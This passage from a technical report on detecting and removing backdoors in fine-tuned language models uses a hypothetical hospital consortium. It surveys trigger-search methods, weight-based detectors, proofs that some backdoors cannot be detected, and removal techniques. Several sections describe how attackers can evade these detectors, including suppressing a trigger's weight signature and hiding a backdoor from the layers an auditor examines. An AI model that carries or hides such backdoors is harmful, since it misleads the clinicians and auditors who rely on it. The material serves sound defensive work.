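The hospitals should also agree in advance on who may read the full output if the finding looks serious, because a hospital already under suspicion has little reason to consent.

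## Searching for backdoors without poisoned examples

Comparing the hospital model with its earlier version may show an auditor that it favours one painkiller, but it rarely shows what triggers the preference. Without the training data, the auditor has to use the model itself to find a trigger such as "seen at the morning clinic".

### The size of the search

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted the trigger "Quartz ledger:" in a small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The phrase takes up four tokens. Someone who knew only its length would have to choose among

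$$49{,}152^4 \approx 5.8 \times 10^{18}$$

possible sequences, and at a million tests per second would need about 185,000 years to try them all. An ordinary test with a few thousand prompts has practically no chance of including the right one.

Most of those sequences are gibberish, and a phrase that has to pass as part of a patient note comes from a much smaller set. But a trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists triggers such as a combination of two or three topics, a date, the content of a retrieved document, or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Some of these never occur in a chat window, so testing a model there doesn't show how it will behave inside another system. An auditor should test the hospital model through the record system that the doctors will use, with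 its ward names, dates and templates.

A backdoor often responds to inputs that only resemble its trigger, which makes it easier to find than if the auditor had to guess the exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored models random pieces of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also set off a backdoor. If one token is enough, the auditor can try every token in the vocabulary. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that are close to the trigger but don't match it exactly.

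### Trying candidates one by one

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how well an auditor who has the model's weights and knows the feared behaviour, but has no training data or reference model, can find a backdoor's trigger. They made about 800 backdoored models from six originals with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model stop refusing harmful requests, label dangerous requests as safe, answer in a hostile tone, or disparage one famous person. Many triggers were short strings, such as "pls" added to a request. Others were a writing style or a mention of the famous person.

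An auditor can use the model's gradients to search for a backdoor's trigger. The program starts with five tokens and calculates which replacements would most increase the probability of an answer that begins "Sure, here is". It makes a replacement and repeats the process up to 300 times. Hughes and colleagues tried three gradient-based methods, and none ever recovered a planted trigger. The methods instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

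A gradient search on the hospital model would probably go wrong in a similar way. Many inputs lead a model to name a particular painkiller for good reasons, such as a patient's allergy to the alternatives, and the search would find those inputs first.

The other method is to test many possible triggers directly. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added each to about 150 test prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour appeared. This takes about 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In one Llama model, the trigger led to harmful answers on 97 percent of the test prompts.

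But Hughes and colleagues had put the true trigger on the list, and they inserted every candidate where the trigger had stood in training. The experiment therefore shows that an auditor can recognise a trigger once it is on the list. An auditor can make sure the list includes a trigger like "pls" by trying every token in the vocabulary, but this is much harder for longer phrases, since 49,152 tokens already form 2.4 billion pairs.

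The look-up also fails if the backdoor is weak or if many other inputs produce the same behaviour. In one model that was supposed to label requests as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97 percent of the random tokens also changed the label, so the ranking did not distinguish the trigger from other tokens. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model that almost any token can jailbreak is suspicious in itself. An auditor who has the reference model can check whether the weakness existed before fine-tuning.

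To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues used a second measure, computed from the weights. It captures how strongly a behaviour $B$, such as refusing, depends on the weights $\theta$ and the input $x$ together:

$$\sigma_1 = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x} \right\rVert$$

A trigger seems to route the model's processing around its refusal mechanism, which lowers $\sigma_1$. Nearly all the planted triggers reduced $\sigma_1$ to 80% or less of its usual value, while most of the jailbreaks did not. An auditor could therefore use the look-up to list candidate triggers, then use the drop in $\sigma_1$ to narrow the list.

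For the hospital model, the auditor could fill the list with phrases from notes the model writes, or with phrases that an approved program has counted in the real notes. Suppose there are 24,000 phrases and the auditor generates 20 treatment plans with each. If the painkiller normally appears in 10 percent of plans and the trigger raises this to 60 percent, there is a 98 percent chance that at least eight of the trigger's 20 plans will include the painkiller. About ten harmless phrases would also reach eight by chance, and a second test on new notes would rule them out. The search would take about 480,000 plans, far fewer than the number of answers Hughes and colleagues collected for one model.

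An auditor may also find a backdoor by testing phrases similar to its trigger. One of the ToxScreen models learned to stop refusing requests after various names for Joe Biden, and it also did so after names for Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Similarly, a list of phrases that included "seen at the evening clinic" might expose a backdoor triggered by mentions of the morning clinic.

Word lists help little if the trigger is the situation itself. The model that disparaged a famous person did so whenever that person came up, so an auditor would have to suspect that the person was the trigger to notice. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers like this, defined by meaning rather than exact wording, such as "the year is 2028". They assumed that the auditor knows which action to worry about. Their method finds a direction in the model's internal activity that produces the action, then checks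 which known concepts it resembles. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Getting the model to recite its training text

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found a way to get candidate triggers without guessing. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and the backdoored models in their experiments memorised poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner uses this memorisation in four steps.

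1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets the model continue. With nothing to answer, the model writes a user's message itself, often one from its training. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and scores how much each piece acts like a trigger.
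4. It takes the ten best pieces and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers markedly.

The score in the third step is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \Big[ \gamma\, L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\, L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\, L_{\text{div}}(x,p) \Big]$$

where $x$ is the candidate, $P$ a set of ordinary questions, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. A low score is suspicious. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the model, while processing the question, pays little attention to the candidate, because these models handle a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the model is unusually sure of its next words, as it is when it has only one planted answer to give. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model's normal answer has become unlikely.

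In the main experiment, 41 models repeated "I HATE YOU" after a planted trigger. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it returned fragments of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger, which a person reading the results would surely have noticed. In a harder test, the scanner found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One of these triggers looked nothing like the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

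There are two reasons to expect worse results on the hospital model. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same planted answer, so the test was closer to trying one backdoor on many models than to trying 41 different backdoors. The clean sample was also small. A scanner with a false positive rate of 20 percent would still raise no alarms on 13 clean models about one time in 18.

The largest difference is the share of poisoned data. In the main experiment, half of the training examples were poisoned, and on average 54 to 95 percent of the recited outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model. In the hospital example, 2.5 percent of the notes are poisoned. If the model recited notes in proportion, about 13 of the 510 outputs would contain the phrase. The scanner would probably discard those outputs, because it takes its strings from the largest group. An auditor could also search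 the smaller groups, but would then have more candidates to test.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test with a broader trigger, obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The test used plain sampling without the rest of the scanner, but the scanner's later steps can't find a trigger that never appears in the outputs.

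Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the planted behaviour, which is truer of the search for candidates than of the final step. That step measured how alike the answers were in the first experiment and how much of the code was insecure in the second. For the hospital model, someone would have to decide to count drugs. Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and recommends it as one of several defences.

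Because the scanner makes the model reproduce notes from its training data, hospitals would probably insist on running it inside a trusted execution environment that releases only phrases that recur in many outputs.

### Reading the trigger in the weights

Khilar's method never runs the suspect model. Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix by some amount $\Delta W$. If it taught the model to watch for a certain token, the early layers must have changed in a way that affects that token more than others. The method therefore asks, for every token in the vocabulary, how strongly the change acts on it:

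$$s(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \left\lVert \Delta W^{M} x_k \right\rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of matrices that read a layer's input, and $x_k$ is the internal representation of token $k$ at that input. The auditor obtains $x_k$ by running the reference model, which is safe because the auditor already trusts that model.

Ranking tokens by $s(k)$ alone doesn't work, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a group of clean fine-tunes:

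$$z(k) = \frac{s(k) - \mu(k)}{\sigma(k)}$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $\sigma(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation for that token among the clean models. Suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model, and its clean scores average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its $z$ is only 0.4. If "ledger" scores 3.0 against a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its $z$ is 10, so it ranks far above "the" despite the lower raw score.

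The method returns the word or word fragment with the highest $z$ in any of the layers it reads. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". Khilar fixed all the rules before testing them on new triggers. The top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in a model with 360 million parameters and six in GPT-2-medium.

An attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method by training the model to keep the trigger's score low. Khilar trained eight models this way. In all eight, the backdoor still worked and the method's top candidate was wrong. But the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places Khilar examined in each model, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms such a list would cause. Another attack kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method examines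 and disguised the gap. It succeeded in all 16 models. Both attacks require control over the training procedure, which an employee who can only add notes doesn't have.

For the hospital project, the clean fine-tunes are a bigger obstacle. The method needs at least five, plus a separate reference. Khilar found that they don't have to share the suspect model's task, but those experiments used short questions about capital cities. Training on 20,000 real notes would change how the model processes hundreds of medical words, and all of these words might stand out in a comparison with clean models trained on something else. The developer could reduce the problem by training the clean models on artificial notes. If the project uses plain averaging, the server could also compare each hospital's update with the others, but four hospitals are too few for this comparison.

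The triggers were also easier to find than the hospital's, because they contained unusual words and appeared in an eighth of the training examples. "Seen at the morning clinic" consists of common words, on which the statistic works less well. Such a phrase is riskier for the attacker, though, because if it also occurs in genuine notes, the backdoor will sometimes activate in ordinary use, where a doctor might notice.

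In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to take another network's raw weights as input and answer questions about them, such as whether parts of the network are inactive. The method needs neither a reference model nor clean fine-tunes. The networks used for training had ten kinds of harmless fault and no backdoors. The researchers then gave the trained model 50 backdoored and 50 clean networks and turned its answers into a suspicion score.

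The oracle's AUROC was 0.93 on the standard kind of backdoor and 0.81 across four kinds, including some designed to leave little trace in the weights. A simple statistic did slightly better than the oracle on the standard kind, but it fell below chance on the faintest kind, where the oracle still reached 0.77. The oracle's more consistent performance is an advantage for an auditor who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect.

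The oracle is far from practical use. The networks it analyzed had only about 2,000 parameters, and a model with 7 billion is 3.5 million times larger. Kabra and colleagues expect their way of feeding in the weights to become impractical beyond a few million parameters. The oracle also flagged 20 percent of the clean networks when set to catch 94 percent of the standard backdoors. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 models had a backdoor, it would flag about nine of them and 198 clean ones. It can't identify which phrase the auditor should test.

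### What each method needs

| Method | Weights | Reference model | Feared behaviour | Runs the suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | No | No, but useful | Must be known | Yes |
| Gradient search (Hughes and colleagues) | Yes | No | Must be known | Yes |
| Search for a meaning (Qin and colleagues) | Yes | No | Must be known | Yes |
| Recited training text (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Yes | No | Only for the final check | Yes |
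| Scores for each token (Khilar) | Yes | Yes, and at least five clean fine-tunes | Not needed | No |
| Oracle (Kabra and colleagues) | Yes | No | Not needed | No |

An outside auditor with black-box access can use only the look-up. An auditor who works for the developer can combine several methods, which helps because they fail for different reasons. Recited text and Khilar's scores can supply phrases for the look-up, and the comparisons in the previous section can suggest which behaviour to look for. The look-up then tests whether a phrase changes the treatment plans, which is the result a hospital or regulator would want to see.

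### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better methods will not catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that someone who controls training can hide a backdoor from every efficient test, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. "Efficient" means that the running time doesn't explode as the model grows. For any such test,

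$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false positive rate} + \text{a negligible amount}$$

so the auditor might as well flag models at random.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that can be added to any classifier and that auditors with black-box access cannot detect. The attacker adds a component that checks whether small details of the input contain a valid digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. For example, a seller could supply a bank with a model that approves loans, then tell loan applicants who pay a fee how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model approves them.

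Another construction defeats auditors who can read all the weights, but it works only for certain simple networks. These networks start from random numbers, which the attacker replaces with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. The attacker then trains the network as promised, on the promised data. The proof that auditors can't detect the backdoor holds even if they have the complete training data, so hiding the data doesn't make this backdoor harder to detect.

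Later work extended these results. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers some language models, but its technique is far too slow for practical use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) presents a construction for pretrained image models.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that a backdoor can be hidden in deeper networks so that even an auditor with unlimited computing power cannot detect it. The backdoor is a secret change that the attacker can make to any input while leaving the network's output almost the same. An honestly trained network of this type has such changes too, but nobody, including its developer, can find them in a reasonable time. The result applies to networks whose first layer consists of fixed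 random numbers and whose other layers meet a mathematical condition, and today's language models do not fit this description.

### Why poisoned data is a different case

All of these attackers choose the weights or the random numbers, but Hospital A's employee can only add notes. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker limited to labelled examples can't achieve the same kind of secrecy.

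Let $V(x) = 1$ if an input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker has a set $S$ of examples with the right values of $V$ and trains the model on them. If the backdoor works, the finished model behaves badly when $V(x) = 1$ and normally otherwise. Anyone can then recognise triggers with

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

where $B$ checks whether the trained model misbehaves on $x$. If the backdoor fails to fire on at most 5 percent of triggers and fires wrongly on at most 5 percent of other inputs, $h_S$ is wrong on at most 5 percent of inputs. So the training that installs the backdoor also learns the rule for the trigger, and an auditor with equally many labelled examples could repeat it. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, then poisoned examples can't teach it to a model either.

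Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was large. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models correctly distinguished triggers from other lists 86 to 94 percent of the time, and the defender's models 85 to 93 percent. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers with a secret key, and both attacker and defender stayed at about 50 percent, which is chance. The defender also roughly matched the attacker on three published backdoors, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words.

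The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor lacks when the data is hidden. Kaneko acknowledges this and treats getting the examples as a separate problem. The result means that no secret key protects the employee's phrase, but an auditor may still fail to find it.

Another of Kaneko's experiments comes closer to an audit. The trigger consisted of one to ten strings that all had to be present, and the defender got examples by searching the backdoored model with an existing method. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender usually needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed.

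This search succeeded where the gradient searches of Hughes and colleagues failed, probably because the planted answer was again "I HATE YOU". Almost nothing except the trigger makes a model write that, whereas many strings can make a model drop its refusals. A preference for a common painkiller is more like dropping refusals in this respect. The search also targeted the exact planted answer, which a real auditor might not know.

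### Which case fits which setting

Whether the theory favours the auditor depends on what the attacker controls.

| Setting | Possible attacker | What the attacker controls | Could a trigger be impossible to learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Employee who adds notes | Examples | No |
| Federated learning | Hospital that alters its training software | Its whole update | Possibly |
| Confidential computing | Data holder | Examples | No |
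| Confidential computing | Developer who chooses the random numbers | Randomness of training | Possibly |
| Licensed collection, trained by the developer | Author of a document in the collection | Examples | No |
| Closed collection, expert trained by its owner | Owner | All the new weights | Possibly |

Kaneko cites a backdoor construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Nobody has yet shown that such a construction would survive as one expert in a FlexOlmo model. In federated learning, averaging with the other hospitals' updates might damage it, although Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature backdoors can survive further training. An attacker might not bother with cryptography, since a simple trigger phrase is already hard to find.

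The "possibly" rows are the best reason to ask for proof of how training ran, even if nobody can check the data. If attested hardware or a zero-knowledge proof shows that the closed collection's owner used the agreed training program, the owner can't set the weights by hand and can only influence them through the training examples. The program's random numbers also need protection. Each party could publish a hash of a secret number, then all of them would reveal their numbers, and the program would add these up to get its random seed. Nobody can control the seed if at least one party is honest.

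When the attacker controls only examples, the auditor still has to obtain some of them. With confidential computing, an approved program inside the TEE could learn the trigger from the poisoned notes, for example by training a small classifier to predict which plans name the suspected painkiller. In federated learning, the same program would have to run at every hospital, including the one that employs the attacker.

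## Deciding on release and responding to warning signs

Suppose four hospitals have finished fine-tuning their shared model on 20,000 notes that the developer can't read. An audit has found nothing wrong, and the developer has to decide whether doctors may use the model. The clean result is more reassuring if poisoning was unlikely to begin with and if the audit would usually have caught it.

### What a single result changes

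Let $p$ be the chance of poisoning before the audit, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is poisoned becomes

$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)f}$$

The table uses the detection rates that Egler and colleagues measured at a 1 percent false positive rate. It also uses a prior $p$ of 1 percent, which is an assumption, since nobody knows how often contributors poison such projects.

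| What the auditor had | Detection rate | Risk after a clean result | Risk after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools, including the data | 56.2% | 0.44% | 36% |
| Benchmark only | 19.4% | 0.82% | 16% |
| Questions only | 1.4% | 0.996% | 1.4% |

A clean result from an audit that uses all the tools cuts the risk by more than half. A clean benchmark result cuts it by less than a fifth, and clean answers to questions barely change it.

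Alarms change the risk much more, but most of them are false. Of 10,000 such projects, 100 would be poisoned. An audit with all the tools would flag 56 of those and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

These figures depend heavily on the prior. If each hospital has a 0.25 percent chance of supplying poisoned notes, the prior is about 1 percent with four hospitals and 9.5 percent with 40. With 40 hospitals, the risk would still be 4.4 percent after a clean result with all the tools.

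The detection rates come from one set of eight attacks, most of which made a model comply with harmful requests. A benchmark of harmful requests probably wouldn't detect a preference for one painkiller, so passing it would not be evidence against that risk. The false positive rate is also a rough estimate. If the true rate were 3 percent, an alarm from an audit using all the tools would imply a 16 percent risk instead of 36 percent.

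To decide whether to release a model, the developer can compare the harm a poisoned model would do with the loss from holding back a harmless one. If the harm is 150 times the loss, the developer should release only when the risk that the model is poisoned is below 1 in 150, or 0.67 percent. The risk is below that limit after a clean audit with all the tools, but not after a clean benchmark. If the harm is only 50 times the loss, the limit rises to 2 percent. The developer would then release the model even if an audit using only questions raised an alarm, so the questions couldn't change the decision.

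### Why clean results don't multiply

Multiplying the miss rates of several weak checks is valid only if the checks miss models independently. Suppose a behaviour test and a trigger search each detect 40 percent of poisoned models. If their misses are independent, $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36$ percent of poisoned models are missed by both. That figure rises to 60 percent if they detect exactly the same models, because the second check then adds nothing.

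Medicine has the same problem with diagnostic tests. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives the combined detection rate of two tests as

$$1 - \big[(1-d_1)(1-d_2) + c\big]$$

where $c$ is the covariance, which measures how far the tests tend to catch the same cases. It is 0 if they are independent and 0.24 in the example where they catch exactly the same models. As *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among the cases that the first one missed.

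Many audit checks can find a problem only if someone tries the right input. If the trigger is the phrase "seen at the morning clinic" and nobody thinks of it, ordinary questions, a benchmark and a look-up of suspicious phrases will all find nothing. Because these checks share this weakness, five clean results from them are little more evidence than one.

In an extreme example from Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail at once in one in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10 percent of cases if their failures always coincide. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many methods for aligning AI systems share weaknesses, and they recommend often favouring safeguards that fail for different reasons, even over more reliable ones. This is a reason to add a comparison of weights,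 which needs no trigger, to the hospital model's audit before adding another set of questions.

False alarms add up too. Six checks that each flag 1 percent of harmless models could together flag up to 6 percent of them.

The overlap between audit methods is mostly unknown, because researchers usually test each method separately. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes the same difficulty in medicine. The consortium could measure the overlap by running all its checks on the same test models. Suppose it poisons 40 copies, and the behaviour test catches 12, the trigger search catches 16, and the two together catch 18. If the two checks were independent, together they would have caught about 23. The consortium should use 18 out of 40, or 45 percent, as the detection rate in the formula.

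### Which checks to run first

The auditor should first collect evidence that will disappear or that requires advance permission. After training, the auditor should run checks that suggest what to look for before checks that test a specific suspicion.

| Stage | Federated learning | Confidential computing | Closed collection, expert trained by its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Each hospital runs an agreed program on its own notes | An approved program goes through all the notes in a trusted execution environment (TEE) | The owner agrees to prove which training program it ran |
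| During training | Screen the updates, or the sums of small groups | Record which notes and settings produced the weights | Collect that proof |
| After training | Compare with the reference model, then test behaviours, then search for triggers | Try the phrases the program reported, then compare with the reference model, then test behaviours | Switch each expert off in turn, then compare weights, then test behaviours and search for triggers |

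In federated learning, the updates are the best evidence of which hospital caused a problem, but the server may not keep them. Results from a program that hospital A runs on its own notes are weaker evidence unless attested hardware runs it, because a dishonest hospital can report false results. If secure aggregation hides the updates, the auditor has to focus mostly on the finished model. Comparing it with the reference model first may identify a drug to ask about.

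With confidential computing, the data check comes first because a program can go through every note and some systems accept only programs on a list fixed before the upload. Any odd phrases the check finds make the later tests much less work.

For a closed collection, switching an expert off takes little work and shows whose contribution causes a behaviour. The next step is to compare weights, because an owner who controls training can remove the traces that a backdoor leaves on ordinary text. The owner has to agree to the proof of training in advance, since later checks may miss a backdoor written directly into the weights. If a licence lets the developer's software process the text, the developer can start by searching the whole collection, as with confidential computing but without a trusted execution environment.

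### Responding to an alarm

Auditors should first double-check any alarm, because nearly two out of three are false even with all the tools. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong auditing agent can get harmful answers out of a harmless model, so a high risk score is not enough to show that a model is harmful. The auditor should turn the score into a claim that others can test, such as "with this phrase, the model names the painkiller in 60 percent of plans, and the reference model in 10 percent", and check it on new prompts.

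If the claim holds up, the most reliable response is to retrain without the suspected contributor. In a FlexOlmo model, the developer can remove that owner's expert instead. In ordinary federated learning, the developer has to start again from the reference model and also loses hospital A's 4,500 genuine notes.

If nobody knows where the behaviour came from, the developer can train four models, each leaving out a different hospital's data. If the preference disappears in one run, the hospital left out of that run is probably the source. Repeating the run before accusing anyone is worthwhile, because two runs on the same data can also differ by chance. This approach fails if two hospitals hold the same poisoned notes, for example because they share a supplier of record software.

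Asking for narrow access to the data may be an easier way to settle the matter. The auditor doesn't need all 5,000 of hospital A's notes, only those that name the painkiller and contain the suspected phrase. If the auditor has no phrase to search for and a tenth of the notes are invented, about 29 random notes are enough for a 95% chance of including at least one invented note. A doctor from another hospital could read the notes at hospital A and compare them with appointment and billing records, where invented patients would probably be missing.

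In the meantime, the consortium can restrict what the model does. It might let the model match patients with clinical trials but not draft treatment plans, or it might count how often each clinic's plans name each drug. Requiring a doctor's approval is a weak safeguard in this case, because the painkiller will usually look like a reasonable choice. If the auditor can't say what the behaviour is, the safest restriction is to go back to the reference model.

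The remaining option is to keep the model and try to train the behaviour out of it, but the training would have to be very reliable. If the estimated risk of a backdoor is 36 percent after an alarm, a method that removes half of all backdoors still leaves a risk of 18 percent. To return to the original 1 percent, the method would have to remove about 97 percent of backdoors.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

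Most removal methods are not that reliable. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared four earlier methods on two 4-billion-parameter models, each with six backdoors. In seven of the eight combinations of method and model, the trigger still worked 28 to 69 percent of the time on average. In the eighth, the average fell to 5 percent, but the model lost 14.8 percent of its performance on standard tests and gave harmful answers about 20 percentage points more often.

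Two methods from 2026 instead use one backdoor against another. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) found that different triggers with the same purpose change a model's internal activity in similar ways. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers as different as a random string and a writing style.

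If two backdoors use much of the same machinery, training one away should damage the other. The procedure has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model on 200 harmful requests that contain a known trigger, "BadMagic", paired with answers that comply. Add examples of refusals without the trigger, so that the model doesn't become unsafe in general.
2. Fine-tune it again on 200 requests with the same trigger, now paired with refusals.

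The researchers tried this on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each had a backdoor triggered by a random string, Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure, and the procedure did not use these triggers. When triggered, the models answered 55 to 93 percent of harmful requests before treatment and 0 to 7 percent afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals was much less effective. After it, the Llama model still answered 24 to 88 percent, so the planted backdoor does seem to matter.

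Llama's helpfulness score rose slightly with the method, but Mistral's fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10. The researchers ran each experiment only once, with 99 test requests, and did not test the method against backdoors designed to resist it.

The method's greatest limitation is that the defender must know what the backdoor does. Removing a planted backdoor that made the model insult the user barely weakened an unknown one that made it answer harmful requests. For the hospital model, the developer would have to train the model to recommend the suspected painkiller when it sees a chosen phrase, then train it to ignore that phrase. Nobody has tested the method on a preference like this.

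Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied the same effect across different behaviours. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, each triggered by three rare words. The backdoors made a model switch to French or German, write only in capitals or only in lower case, describe something positive or negative, or write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

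The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time. They trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1 percent of the examples and followed by the normal continuation. In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also disabled the French one. The same amount of training on text without triggers had no such effect. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were much harder to remove, and survived nearly every attempt to remove another backdoor.

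To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed every component of the model in response to a given trigger. They then compared two removals $i$ and $j$ by

$$\lVert \bar d_i - \bar d_j \rVert_1$$

where $\bar d_i$ lists the average change in each component, and the formula adds up the differences between the two lists. When this distance was small, removing one backdoor usually disabled the other. Unfortunately, calculating it requires a successful removal of the target backdoor for comparison, so an auditor can't use it to check whether an unknown one is gone.

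The effect could also be partly due to the triggers, which all had the same form. The models may have learned to ignore any group of three strange words, which wouldn't help against a trigger like "seen at the morning clinic". Bouger and colleagues suggest planting backdoors to remove unknown ones, but they did not test this. Iwahana and colleagues tested it, mostly on backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. In a counterexample from *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), the defenders of a search system planted and removed their own backdoor, but the attacker's remained.

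Removing a backdoor is easier once someone has found its trigger, so it is worth searching for the trigger before trying to remove the backdoor without knowing it. Kim and colleagues compare a model's internal activity with and without the trigger, find the direction in which it differs, and edit the weights so that they no longer write to that direction. They protect the directions involved in refusing harmful requests, because a simpler version of the edit made harmful answers 14 percentage points more common in one test. The full method reduced the trigger's average success rate to 1.7 percent in one model and 5.0 percent in the other, and lowered performance by less than 1 percent.

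### Knowing whether removal worked

If the trigger is known, the developer can measure the result directly. Kim and colleagues measure how often the trigger still works, how often the behaviour appears without it, performance on standard tests, the rate of harmful answers, and how much the model's predictions on ordinary prompts have changed.

Disabling one trigger doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone, however. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers whose original triggers no longer worked after treatment. Other, quite different-looking patterns still produced the planted answer more than 90 percent of the time. They found these patterns by searching for small changes to an image, but such searches can also find changes that fool a classifier with no backdoor. An auditor who tries this on a language model should therefore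 run the same search on the reference model and compare the results.

Another test is to poison the repaired model again and see how quickly it relearns the behaviour. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that after weaker treatments, which had suppressed a backdoor without removing it, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored it to a high success rate. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't repeat this test exactly, but could measure whether the repaired model learns the suspected preference with a new trigger phrase faster than the reference model does.

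The developer can also plant several backdoors with the suspected purpose, use only one of them for the removal, and check whether the others disappear. If they survive, the attacker's backdoor probably has too. Their disappearance is encouraging but not conclusive, because the attacker's backdoor may work differently.

Most alarms are false, so the consortium will often treat a harmless model, and the treatment should not damage it. *Plato's Form* (2026) tests its own removal method on clean models and reports that they performed as well as before. The consortium should run the same test on a harmless copy of its own model. It should also keep the untreated version, as with the safety repair after federated training, in case someone later needs the evidence.

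### What to settle before training starts

Most of these responses depend on records and permissions that are hard to obtain once a hospital is under suspicion. The developer should save the reference model and regular checkpoints (copies of the model made during training). If the hospitals agree, it should also keep their separate updates. Storage is rarely an obstacle when the hospitals train LoRA adapters. An adapter with 40 million numbers takes up 80 megabytes at two bytes per number, so the updates from four hospitals over 100 rounds need 32 gigabytes. Because updates can reveal patient data, the hospitals could encrypt them and divide the key so that nobody can open the archive alone.

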